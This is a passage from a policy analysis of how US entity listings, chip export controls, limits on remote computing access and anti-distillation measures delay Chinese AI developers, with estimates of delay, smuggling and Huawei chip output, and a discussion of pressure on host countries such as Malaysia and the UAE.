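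Huawei could survive this because it had a large telecoms business and strong support from the Chinese state, and it increased its research spending every year. American officials also granted many exceptions. Between November 2020 and April 2021, they approved licences for suppliers to sell $61 billion of goods to Huawei, although suppliers rarely ship everything a licence allows. A start-up with few other products would have found it harder to wait three years for chips.

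The Huawei case is therefore better evidence about cutting off chips than about blacklisting. National rules already restrict Chinese AI developers' access to the best chips, so a listing can only remove some of the access that remains. If a listing took away a tenth of a developer's compute when its project had one year of work left, and the project's methods were improving threefold a year, the delay would be about 19 days.

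### Renamed, relocated and late-listed companies

Even this small loss depends on the committee listing the right companies, and companies can change faster than the committee updates its list. In 2019 the United States listed Sugon, a maker of servers and supercomputers with military customers. Its executives formed a new company, Nettrix, which used Sugon's technology and kept working with Nvidia, Intel and Microsoft, according to a *New York Times* investigation that TechRepublic summarises. The United States listed Nettrix in March 2025, almost six years after Sugon.

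Inspur had little need to create a new company to get around its blacklisting, because the United States left out its subsidiaries when it listed the parent group in 2023. Intel and IBM soon resumed business with some of them. One subsidiary moved its registered address about two kilometres away from the parent's, possibly to look more independent. Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, points out that the loophole for subsidiaries was well known before the Commerce Department closed it in 2025. The Edge Malaysia reports that Huawei likewise used a network of suppliers and partners, some of which the department listed only in late 2024.

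In September 2025, BIS issued a rule that automatically covered any company at least half owned by listed firms. It suspended the rule for a year that November as part of a trade truce with China. Had the rule been in force when Inspur was listed, it would have covered Inspur's majority-owned subsidiaries immediately, but not Nettrix if former executives owned it themselves.

Trade talks have also delayed approved listings. In June 2026 Reuters reported that the committee had approved listing DeepSeek, the memory chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other companies in 2025, but that Commerce had not published the listings (*US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek*, Straits Times, 2026). Reuters' sources said that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of raising tensions with Beijing. BIS had added nobody since October,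 the longest gap in more than a decade.

The committee's procedure sets a deadline for voting but none for publishing the result, so an administration can hold a listing back without reversing the vote. This causes problems beyond the case of DeepSeek, because many of the affected companies were obscure, and one source said that American suppliers might not know what they did. Dozens of others had come to officials' attention for selling restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities.

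### Objections and the American answer

Chinese companies mostly argue that the United States has its facts wrong. BAAI said it was shocked that Washington would list a private non-profit research institution, according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*. Alibaba says its services are for shopping, logistics and businesses, and that its Singapore unit never diverted restricted chips.

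The Chinese government objects to the practice itself, saying that Washington stretches the idea of national security to hold back Chinese companies. Its foreign ministry repeated this complaint after the report on the withheld listings, according to NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek Spared For Now*. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that, after the exclusion order against DeepSeek, the commerce ministry called the order discriminatory and promised to take "all necessary measures" to protect Chinese companies.

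The United States responds that these companies help China's armed forces. In BIS's *Commerce Further Restricts China's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the United States would not let adversaries use American technology to strengthen their militaries. A State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek supported Chinese military and intelligence operations and tried to get advanced chips through shell companies in South-East Asia.

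Outsiders can seldom judge who is right, because a listing notice gives a reason in a sentence or two and usually no evidence. Both accounts of a company may also be true, since a shop and an army can use the same model. A government that wants other countries to respect its blacklist will need to publish more of what it knows, although any disclosure puts its sources at risk.

### Chinese blacklists

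China can blacklist American companies as well. In October 2024 it sanctioned Skydio, a drone maker that had sold drones to Taiwan's fire service. Skydio lost its battery supplier and had to ration customers to one battery per drone. It did not expect new suppliers to help until the following spring. The sanctions worked quickly because Skydio relied on batteries from China that it could not easily buy elsewhere.

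An American AI laboratory buys little directly from China, so blacklisting it would achieve less. Beijing could do more harm by blacklisting the companies that build the laboratory's servers and data centres. Those companies might then have to choose between the laboratory and their Chinese suppliers, much as lobbyists in Washington had to choose between Alibaba and defence contractors.

### Getting off the list

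A blacklist can make a company comply if the company depends on American supplies and can meet the demand without ruining itself. In April 2018 the Commerce Department banned American firms from supplying the Chinese telecoms company ZTE, which had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE used American chips in many of its products and halted its main operations within a month. It then paid a $1 billion fine, set aside another $400 million, replaced its board and accepted American-chosen monitors. The department lifted the ban in July.

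Zhipu has not been offered such a settlement. BIS can remove a company that has stopped the activity that led to its listing and is unlikely to resume it, but Zhipu was listed for advanced AI research, which is its business. Zhipu could try to show that its research no longer helps the Chinese military, but it cannot control who uses its published models. Removal would then require every agency on the committee to agree, unless a higher committee or the President settled the matter. A listing like Zhipu's therefore works as denial and gives the company little reason to change its behaviour.

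The notice that listed Zhipu also removed three Indian nuclear organisations. India had not given up its nuclear weapons, and BIS justified the removal by citing the value of closer cooperation with India on energy and technology. A Chinese developer could reasonably conclude that its chances of removal depend more on relations between Washington and Beijing than on anything it does.

### What a listing tells Beijing

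A listing is a more costly signal than an exclusion order, because it loses American companies sales for as long as it lasts. In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), Matteo Crosignani of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and his colleagues found that American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls lost about $130 billion in stock market value, and that their profits and employment fell. The suppliers also became more likely to drop Chinese customers whom the controls did not cover. A government that accepts such losses shows some resolve, although much less than it would by risking a war.

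In March 2025 Kessler said that BIS was sending "a clear, resounding message" with its new listings. Within a year, according to Reuters' sources, he was holding back more than 100 others to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. China supplies rare earth minerals that American carmakers, chipmakers and defence firms need, and the withheld listings undercut that message by giving China's leaders reason to think that the threat of retaliation was working.

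An approved but unpublished listing could still be useful in a private demand, because BIS could publish it as soon as the deadline passed. But DeepSeek has known since at least June 2026 that a listing was likely, so it has had months to stock up on American goods and find other suppliers.

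## Cutting off chips, rented computing and model access

A blacklist affects only the companies on it, and a blacklisted developer may be able to buy through another company. The United States therefore also restricts sales of advanced chips to China as a whole, and since November 2026 it has limited how many such chips Chinese companies can rent abroad. American AI developers are also trying to stop Chinese competitors from training models on their models' outputs. Together these measures take away more of what a project needs than any milder step, so their effect on its schedule should be easier to detect.

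### Chip controls and their reversals

BIS compares chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations a chip does per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

| Date | American step | What it stopped | Best Nvidia chip China could still buy |
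|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for chips with both high computing speed and fast links to other chips | A100, H100 | A800, later H800 |
| October 2023 | Licences for powerful chips whatever the speed of their links | A800, H800 | H20 |
| December 2024 | Licences for high-bandwidth memory | Separate sales of the memory | H20 |
| April 2025 | Licences for the H20 | H20 | Weaker chips |
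| July 2025 | Promise to grant H20 licences | Nothing new | H20 |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of H200 licences | Nothing new | H200 |

The 2022 rules also covered supercomputers and chipmaking equipment (Mondaq, *BIS Imposes New Controls*, 2022). But they restricted a chip only if its links to other chips were fast, so Nvidia slowed the links and kept selling. Its H800 did the same calculations as the H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

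BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) took effect on 17 November 2023 and closed this gap. It replaced the link-speed test with a test of performance density, a chip's TPP divided by its area, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). Nvidia then designed the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 was about 15 percent of the H100's and just under the new limits. The H20 was poor for training, but its fast memory made it good at running trained models. A year later BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data.

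In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 too, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for chips it could no longer sell. Three months later the government reversed the decision. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the H20 was part of a trade deal in which China agreed to supply rare earth magnets. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from the sales, and in December President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 in return for 25 percent.

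The H200 calculates as fast as the H100 and has more memory, so allowing its sale to China again offered Chinese buyers a computing speed that Washington had withheld since late 2023. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that BIS would refuse licences to export such chips to China. The rule caps shipments to China at half the volume sold in the United States and requires checks on who uses the chips remotely. By then Beijing had been discouraging companies from buying Nvidia's chips, and Chinese buyers placed few orders.

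### From selling chips to renting them

Chinese developers could pass up the H200 partly because they could rent better chips abroad. BIS had long advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. In May 2026 it confirmed that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries, wherever they are, need a licence to receive advanced chips, as CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. But a Malaysian company could buy the same chips and rent them to one of those subsidiaries.

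The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 was meant to stop this. According to The National Law Review (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, access to more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo, or to their foreign subsidiaries. Suppose a data centre has 5,000 H100s and rents 500 to one Chinese company and 300 to another. Those 800 chips come to about 12.7 million TPP, so the centre is over the limit. The operator can't avoid the limit by dividing the customers between two sites that it runs as a single system, because the rule counts linked data centres together.

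The rule also covers chips that are already installed. If an operator bought chips to serve Malaysian banks and now wants to rent them to a Chinese developer, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs its permission. This applies even if the operator had no part in the original import, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers that deliver chips without a licence must warn their customers about this, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

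Enforcing a limit on renting requires knowing who the customers are. Suppliers must find out whether a data centre checks who owns its customers, and if the centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use. A Chinese developer also can't avoid the limit by hiring a foreign company to do the work. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that the limit covers computing for a non-Chinese customer that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. The main exemption is for systems that only rank or recommend products and content, such as those used by online shops.

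Data centres that were already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. BIS will judge each application separately. An operator that carries on without a licence faces "future export restrictions", which would seriously affect a business that has to replace its chips every few years. The same rule requires licences for chip sales to several countries that host such data centres.

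BIS may not have the power to do all this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, 2026), but it has not become law. WilmerHale also finds that the rule does not identify which prohibition existing providers would need a licence to avoid. An operator with a valuable Chinese contract might therefore fight the rule, although one that depends on Nvidia for its next delivery has good reason to comply.

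### How much computing the limit allows

Twelve million TPP is equivalent to about 758 H100s or H200s, which each have a TPP of 15,832. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives TechCrunch's rounder figure of 750 H100s. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, which reduces the allowance to around 333 chips.

The limit is strict even by the standards of earlier American rules. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have let a buyer in most countries import up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). That is equivalent to about 1,700 H100s. The government never enforced the rule and has now repealed it.

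Frontier training clusters are far larger than the limit allows. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, opened its Colossus data centre in 2024 with about 100,000 H100s, 132 times the limit, and developers have built bigger ones since. A training run of 10^27 operations would take 100,000 H100s nine to ten months. At the same efficiency, it would take the 758 H100s allowed under the limit more than a century.

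But 758 chips are useful for smaller jobs. The final training run of DeepSeek-V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which 758 H100s could supply in about five months. A developer could also rent several hundred chips from each of ten unconnected operators. It could not easily train one large model that way, but it could run separate experiments or generate training data. BIS says an older rule already requires a licence for chips exported on behalf of a Chinese company that uses more than half of a data centre's computing, so the developer would have to use no more than half at each site to stay within the rules.

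Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for access to Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report. At the rental price of $7.19 an hour that one index gave for the Blackwell B300 that autumn, $150 million would rent about 2,400 chips for a year, roughly ten times the new limit. A long contract would probably cost less per hour, so the same money would rent more chips.

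### What insiders expect at Z.ai and Moonshot

The Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), is the best available evidence on delay, though it relies on unnamed people who know Z.ai and Moonshot. Z.ai's GLM-5.5, which has about 3 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), was due in November 2026 and is late. One source said the company had hoped to finish it by the end of the year, but the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

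Z.ai's delay so far probably has little to do with the November rule. The rule took effect with less than two weeks left in the month the model was due, and existing providers had another three months to obtain licences. The source blamed the delay partly on American developers' defences against distillation. A very large model can also run late for ordinary technical reasons, which companies prefer not to disclose.

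On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets the model perform as well as those with 2 to 3 trillion. If that is true, Z.ai has made up for some of its missing chips with a better method, as the delay formula assumes developers will.

The Moonshot forecast is easier to test against that formula. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so six months is its real recent pace. If a release takes half a year at full compute and a whole year after a cut, the formula reduces to

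f = √a / (1 + √a),

where f is the share of compute that the project loses and a is the yearly gain in efficiency.

| Yearly efficiency gain (a) | Share of compute Moonshot would have to lose |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 2.5-fold | 61% |
| 3-fold | 63% |
| 6-fold | 71% |

The forecast therefore makes sense if Moonshot gets half to two-thirds of its training compute, or a little more, from abroad. That is plausible, since Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on foreign data centres than other Chinese developers do.

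The formula also suggests that, with a threefold yearly gain, a single loss of 63 percent can put a project at most about 11 months behind, so the delay would not keep growing by six months with every release. The delay could exceed 11 months if Moonshot also could not add new chips while it waited.

There are several reasons to expect a shorter delay than the source did. The source's estimate assumes that Moonshot loses all the compute it rents abroad, but some of its providers may get licences, and GSMinfo reports that Moonshot is looking for capacity in Europe and plans to use Chinese chips. If it replaced half of the lost compute, the formula gives an interval of about eight months instead of 12. Moonshot has also been losing access to American models' outputs, which may account for part of the expected delay. Finally, the source is an insider, and a company that wants Beijing to allocate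 it more domestic chips has a reason to describe its shortage as severe.

Other Chinese developers would lose less. A developer that expects to finish a model in a year but loses the fifth of its compute that it rents abroad would finish about 51 days late, assuming a threefold yearly gain.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Four years of chip controls have not put Chinese AI models several years behind American ones. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Epoch combines many tests into one index and measures how long Chinese models take to match a score that an American model has reached.

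More recent assessments broadly agree. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at GovAI, an AI governance research centre, writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year consistently put Chinese models months behind, even though people in Washington keep saying China is about to catch up.

Part of the seven-month gap would probably exist without the controls, since American developers started earlier and spend more. The controls might have delayed China by more than seven months if Chinese developers would otherwise have overtaken American ones, but there is little sign of that.

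China's disadvantage in computing is much larger than its disadvantage in models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 study by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, found that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing performance of the AI supercomputers they tracked, and China about 15 percent. Their data ended in March 2025 and covered only a minority of the world's AI supercomputers. They also counted computers by location, so chips that Chinese companies rented in Malaysia did not count as Chinese.

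Chinese developers have a fivefold disadvantage in chips but lag by only seven months, which suggests that they make up for missing compute in other ways. They rent computing abroad and learn from published research and the outputs of American models. The November rule and the defences against distillation target two of these methods, so the past gap may not be a reliable predictor of the future gap. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expects the gap to widen in the near term.

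### Withholding model outputs

Distillation lets a developer use less computing because the owner of the more capable model has already done the trial and error that produced good answers.

Anthropic said in February 2026 that it had found about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that exchanged more than 16 million messages with its Claude models, and attributed them to the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. GSMinfo reports that Anthropic later counted nearly 200 million exchanges, in campaigns that may have involved Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. The rise could reflect better detection as well as more distillation. OpenAI says it stopped an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning and linked part of the attempt to people associated with Moonshot. The Chinese companies denied the accusations or did not comment. Moonshot attributes the improvements in Kimi K3 to a design change.

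Even 200 million exchanges contain little text compared with what a model learns from. If each produced 2,000 tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write), they would total 400 billion tokens, while Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion. The exchanges are valuable for their quality, and developers use such answers mainly in post-training, the later stage, when a model learns to perform particular tasks well. Pretraining, the first stage, uses most of the chips. Chan therefore expects anti-distillation measures to slow updates of existing models first, and limits on rented computing to slow the next generation.

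American developers defend themselves in three main ways. They restrict who can use their models. Since September 2025, Anthropic has barred companies with majority Chinese ownership wherever they operate, and OpenAI asks organisations to verify their identity before they can use some models. Developers also limit what users can see. OpenAI, for example, shows a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. Finally, they look for groups of accounts that send large numbers of similar questions and block those accounts.

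These defences can fail if one supplier is less strict than the others. GSMinfo reports that Moonshot started using models from Google and Meta as it became harder to get answers from OpenAI and Anthropic. A block by all the leading American developers would work better, but every developer loses some honest customers when it tightens its checks.

A government can shut out foreign users altogether, as the United States did in June 2026 when it briefly suspended foreign access to Anthropic's models. Because a suspension like this blocks every foreign user, it works without anyone having to tell a disguised Chinese developer from a real customer. But it also cuts off companies in allied countries, which gives them a reason to choose a supplier whose service Washington cannot suspend overnight. If the suspension is short, a Chinese developer loses only the answers it would have collected during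 those days.

Withholding outputs has another weakness for a government that fears a rival's lasting dominance. It slows a follower that uses distillation to catch up with a better model, but a project already ahead of all others has no better model to learn from and loses nothing.

China can do little of this in return. American developers don't rely on Chinese chips or rent computing in China. Many Western companies build on Chinese open models, but a developer cannot recall a model it has published. Beijing could stop its companies from publishing new ones, which would hurt those Western users more than it would slow the leading American laboratories.

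### Whether cut-offs speed up Chinese chipmaking

The main objection to chip controls is that they give China a reason to replace American chips with its own. Once it does, Washington can no longer use chips as leverage, and Nvidia loses a large market. Chinese developers who have to adapt their software to Huawei's Ascend chips may never switch back.

Production figures suggest that this has not gone very far, although the available estimates date from 2025 and vary widely.

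| Source and date | Estimate of Huawei's Ascend output |
|---|---|
| Jeffrey Kessler, head of BIS, June 2025 | At most 200,000 chips in 2025 |
| SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, September 2025 | About 800,000 chips in 2025 |
| Bloomberg, September 2025 | Huawei planned about 600,000 of its leading 910C chips in 2026 |

Some of the difference comes from stockpiles. SemiAnalysis counted chips Huawei could assemble from processors that TSMC had made for it through an intermediary before 2025. The count shows how much computing Huawei could deliver, but not that China could make that many processors each year.

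Memory may limit production more than processors do. Each 910C needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and Huawei used foreign memory that it or its suppliers had stockpiled before the December 2024 export controls. SemiAnalysis expected the Chinese memory maker CXMT to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for about 250,000 chips. Huawei has since announced its own memory for its next Ascend chips, which may loosen this limit, but producing millions of stacks is difficult.

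On paper, Huawei's 910C chip has about four-fifths of the computing speed of Nvidia's H100. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations used generous assumptions about Huawei's output and still estimated that its chips would together provide only about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Huawei would make more chips each year, but Nvidia would improve its chips and expand production faster.

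Despite those percentages, China could still supply one important project. At four-fifths of an H100 each, 250,000 chips equal about 200,000 H100s, twice as many as Colossus had when it opened. A government that feared losing a race for superintelligence could give most of a year's production to a single laboratory. Ordinary companies would then run short of chips, but that laboratory could build a large cluster despite a chip ban.

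Reliability is a separate obstacle, because a large training run needs thousands of chips to work together for weeks, and one failure can interrupt all of them. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Ascend chips, run into repeated technical problems and gone back to Nvidia for training. Triolo told VOA that China's chip industry still struggles to provide enough computing for training, and called 2027 "a critical year" for showing whether Chinese systems can sustain long runs.

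Selling more Nvidia chips to China would probably not slow Huawei much in the short run. If factories and memory limit its output, Huawei can sell all the Ascend chips it makes whether or not Nvidia is in the market. China was also subsidising its chip industry years before the October 2022 export controls. Sales of American chips would affect software more, because engineers who can use Nvidia's familiar tools have less reason to learn Huawei's. Chan thinks developers who have already adapted will have a head start and that Chinese AI will become less vulnerable to cut-offs over time.

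The objection that a cut-off encourages China to make its own chips is stronger for an official who expects dangerous AI in ten years than for one who expects it in two. Chinese factories probably cannot replace a large part of the chips lost to a complete cut-off within two years, but after ten the cut-off may have helped to create an industry that would make a later cut-off useless.

### Selling a chip gives up the power to withdraw it

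The United States now limits a Chinese company to a few hundred advanced chips at a foreign data centre, yet oddly it will consider licences for the same company to buy thousands of H200s and install them in China. After the November rule, a developer that used to rent Blackwell chips in Malaysia may decide to buy H200s after all.

This is the wrong way round for a government that might one day need to stop a project, because a rival that rents computing is easier to coerce than one that owns its chips. The United States can press a foreign data centre to close a customer's account within days, but it cannot put an H200 chip in Beijing out of use without sabotage. There is therefore a case for letting Chinese developers rent under supervision and saving the cut-off for an emergency.

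The supervision would have to be good, though. Until an emergency came, Chinese developers would be training better models on the rented chips, and a developer that knows its access could end has a strong reason to use it quickly. If the emergency is rapid recursive self-improvement, a project might need only a few more weeks of computing by the time anyone recognises the danger. As a possible compromise, BIS could license named data centres to serve Chinese customers on condition that they report large training runs.

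### What the reversals tell Beijing

Like blacklistings, chip controls show some resolve because they cost American companies sales. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, and the government knew that a large American company would object. But Washington allowed the sales again after three months, when China had rare earths to offer. Beijing could reasonably conclude that it can get a control lifted by offering something in return. Washington's demand for a share of Nvidia's revenue also weakened the claim that the chips were too dangerous to sell.

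The November rule is harder to dismiss because it took effect on the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and a government anxious to avoid a quarrel would have waited. But its announcement suggests hesitation. BIS (2026) stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, and WilmerHale takes this unusual wording as a sign that parts of the government disagreed about issuing it. Chinese officials who noticed the wording may expect the rule's opponents to win the next argument.

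The chip controls and the November rule don't require China to do anything about an AI project. When the Biden administration introduced the controls, national security adviser Jake Sullivan said that in advanced chips the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible". Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Without an upper limit on the lead, China has no condition to meet. The measures therefore work as denial, and they have to be justified by any delay they cause rather than by Chinese compliance.

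Before the deadline of 17 February 2027, Washington could instead tell Beijing that it will license the data centres serving a particular developer if that developer accepts a limit on its next training run and lets the data centres report its use of their chips. The operators can count those chips and see when they are busy, which makes the limit easier to verify than one on research in Beijing. China could also check quickly whether Washington had kept its promise by seeing whether the developer still had its rented chips on 18 February.

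## Pressing the countries that host or supply the computing

The American limit on rented chips applies mainly to data centres in other countries. Their governments decide how closely anyone checks the data centres' customers, whether customs officers inspect server shipments, and whether a company that breaks American rules also breaks local law. A state imposing a cut-off needs help from these governments to make it work, and from the few countries that make the machines for producing advanced chips.

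### What a leak does to the delay

A developer that cannot buy chips directly can rent them abroad, buy them through a foreign subsidiary or pay smugglers. Suppose a developer planned to double its compute every six months, its methods improve threefold a year, and its project needs four years of work from today's fleet. Without a ban, it would finish in about 11 and a half months. The table shows the delay if a ban stops most but not all of the new chips.

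| Share of planned new chips that still arrives | Delay |
|---|---|
| None | 6.9 months |
| 10% | 4.8 months |
| 25% | 3.2 months |
| 50% | 1.7 months |

A leak of a tenth removes almost a third of the delay, and a leak of a quarter removes more than half. A few uncooperative countries can therefore undermine a ban that most others respect.

Washington has five main ways to win over a third country or work around it:

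| Tool | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Licence conditions | The sender supplies only buyers who check and report their customers | Buyers can lie |
| Threats to the host's own supply | A host that lets chips through may lose access to them | Honest buyers suffer too |
| Extraterritorial rules | The sender claims authority over foreign goods made with its technology | Allies resent it |
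| Listing local firms | The sender blacklists a particular company | Its owners can start another |
| Inducements | A host that breaks with the rival gets investment or easier access to chips | The sender has to trust the host |

The United States has used blacklists even in friendly countries. The 140 companies and organisations that BIS added to the Entity List in December 2024 included some in Japan, South Korea and Singapore, according to Holland & Knight (2024).

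### Licences for host countries

In October 2023, after seeing Chinese buyers use third countries to get restricted goods, BIS extended its chip controls to places such as the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). The much broader AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have given 18 allies and partners free access to advanced chips and capped access for many other countries, but the Trump administration dropped it that May amid protests from industry and American partners, Morrison Foerster notes.

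Dropping the rule created confusion about licensing. Quartz (2026) reports that Chinese companies may then have bought advanced chips without a licence through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. BIS maintains that such purchases had required a licence since 2023.

The November 2026 rule targets five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips there, whoever the buyer's customers are. BIS decides case by case, and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists two criteria that concern the host government: how effective its own export controls are and how well it works with BIS on enforcement. A Malaysian company's chance of getting chips therefore depends partly on what Malaysian officials do. The Commerce Secretary can add countries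 to the list, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), so other hosts have reason to tighten their controls before he adds them.

Buyers with an American headquarters or parent company don't need this licence, as long as the supplier reports each month what it shipped and to whom. The exemption favours Microsoft over a Malaysian competitor, but it makes sense if Washington may one day want to shut off a customer quickly, because it can give orders to an American company but can only threaten a Malaysian one with the loss of future chips. The separate limit on renting to Chinese customers still applies to American-owned data centres.

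The UAE gets better terms. In July 2026 BIS gave it easier access to many military and industrial goods but kept the licence requirement for advanced chips, with exceptions for approved buyers. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) lists these buyers: the UAE's government agencies, the Emirati AI company G42 and its cloud business Core42, and eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. G42 and Core42 have until 6 April 2027 to become American companies or apply to keep their status. Other buyers still need a licence, but under the November rule BIS presumes it will approve their applications.

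In the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), BIS attributed the upgrade to the country's export controls, its military partnership with the United States and its investments there. BIS values those investments at more than $1 trillion. A poorer host could improve its customs checks but could not match that investment. Even an approved Emirati data centre still needs permission to rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies.

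### Megaspeed and Apex

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company with a Malaysian subsidiary called Speedmatrix, shows how long it can take to act against a single supplier. In 2022, Nvidia introduced Alibaba to the business that became Megaspeed, according to a report in The Information summarised in Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links*. Alibaba would rent Megaspeed's Nvidia chips. Such deals became common across Asia when the United States restricted chip sales to China later that year.

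Alibaba handled its side of the arrangement through Apex, a Singapore subsidiary it set up in July 2023. CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* reports that an unnamed source told Reuters Apex had paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance for computing in South-East Asia. At the rental price of $7.19 an hour for a Blackwell B300, that would pay for about 67,000 chips for a year, although the contracts may run longer. Some suppliers pledged assets as security. The Straits Times' *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* cites company records showing that Speedmatrix pledged computer equipment to Apex in June 2024.

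American officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 over suspicions that it was sending restricted chips on to China. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for its records of sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and American and Singaporean officials inspected a site and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive.

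The United States did not blacklist anyone for another 17 months. In early November 2026 the press reported that American authorities suspected the former chief executive of spying for China. The Chinese foreign ministry called the allegation unsubstantiated. On 13 November Treasury Secretary Bessent publicly complained that the Commerce Department had still not listed the company. The department listed it on 23 November, along with Apex and five other firms connected with Megaspeed.

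Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous", said Apex had "never diverted" restricted chips, and said it would use every legal means to protect its rights. Alibaba's denial could be true even if it trained its models on Megaspeed's chips, because renting computing abroad did not generally require a licence at the time. BIS has published no specific finding against Apex.

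A developer that doubles its compute every six months has about seven times as much after 17 months. Nvidia probably limited the damage when it stopped selling to Megaspeed, but the company kept the chips it already had. Listing Megaspeed in June 2025 would also have warned other operators much sooner.

### How many chips smugglers move

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips, and the main public estimates date from 2025. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. They worked from public evidence, including press reports of individual deals. The range is wide because outsiders can see little of the trade.

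If all 140,000 were H100s, they would match the computing speed of about 940,000 H20s, which Nvidia could then legally sell to China. They would also outnumber the chips in xAI's Colossus when it opened. At the low end of the range, 10,000 chips could still train a model like DeepSeek-V3 but would make little difference to China's total.

In July 2025, the *Financial Times* concluded from sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people involved that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. A server with eight B200 chips was selling there for about $490,000, so $1 billion would buy roughly 16,000 chips in such servers. The FT figure is a minimum for one quarter and covers newer chips, so it can't be compared directly with the 2024 figure.

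Court cases give firmer but much smaller numbers. In December 2025 the US Justice Department said that one network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors can count only the smuggling they find, and a rise in cases may mean better policing rather than more smuggling.

None of these figures includes chips that are legally in Malaysia but used by Chinese customers. A government that stopped all smuggling could still leave a large part of a developer's computing untouched. Tighter limits on renting may also increase smuggling, because a developer that loses its rented chips will pay more for illegal ones.

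### G42's break with Huawei

G42, the company leading the UAE's AI effort, is the best example of what an inducement can achieve. It had worked with Chinese suppliers, including Huawei. These ties worried American officials, who from October 2023 could refuse the licences G42 needed for advanced chips. G42's chief executive told a newspaper that the company could not work with both sides.

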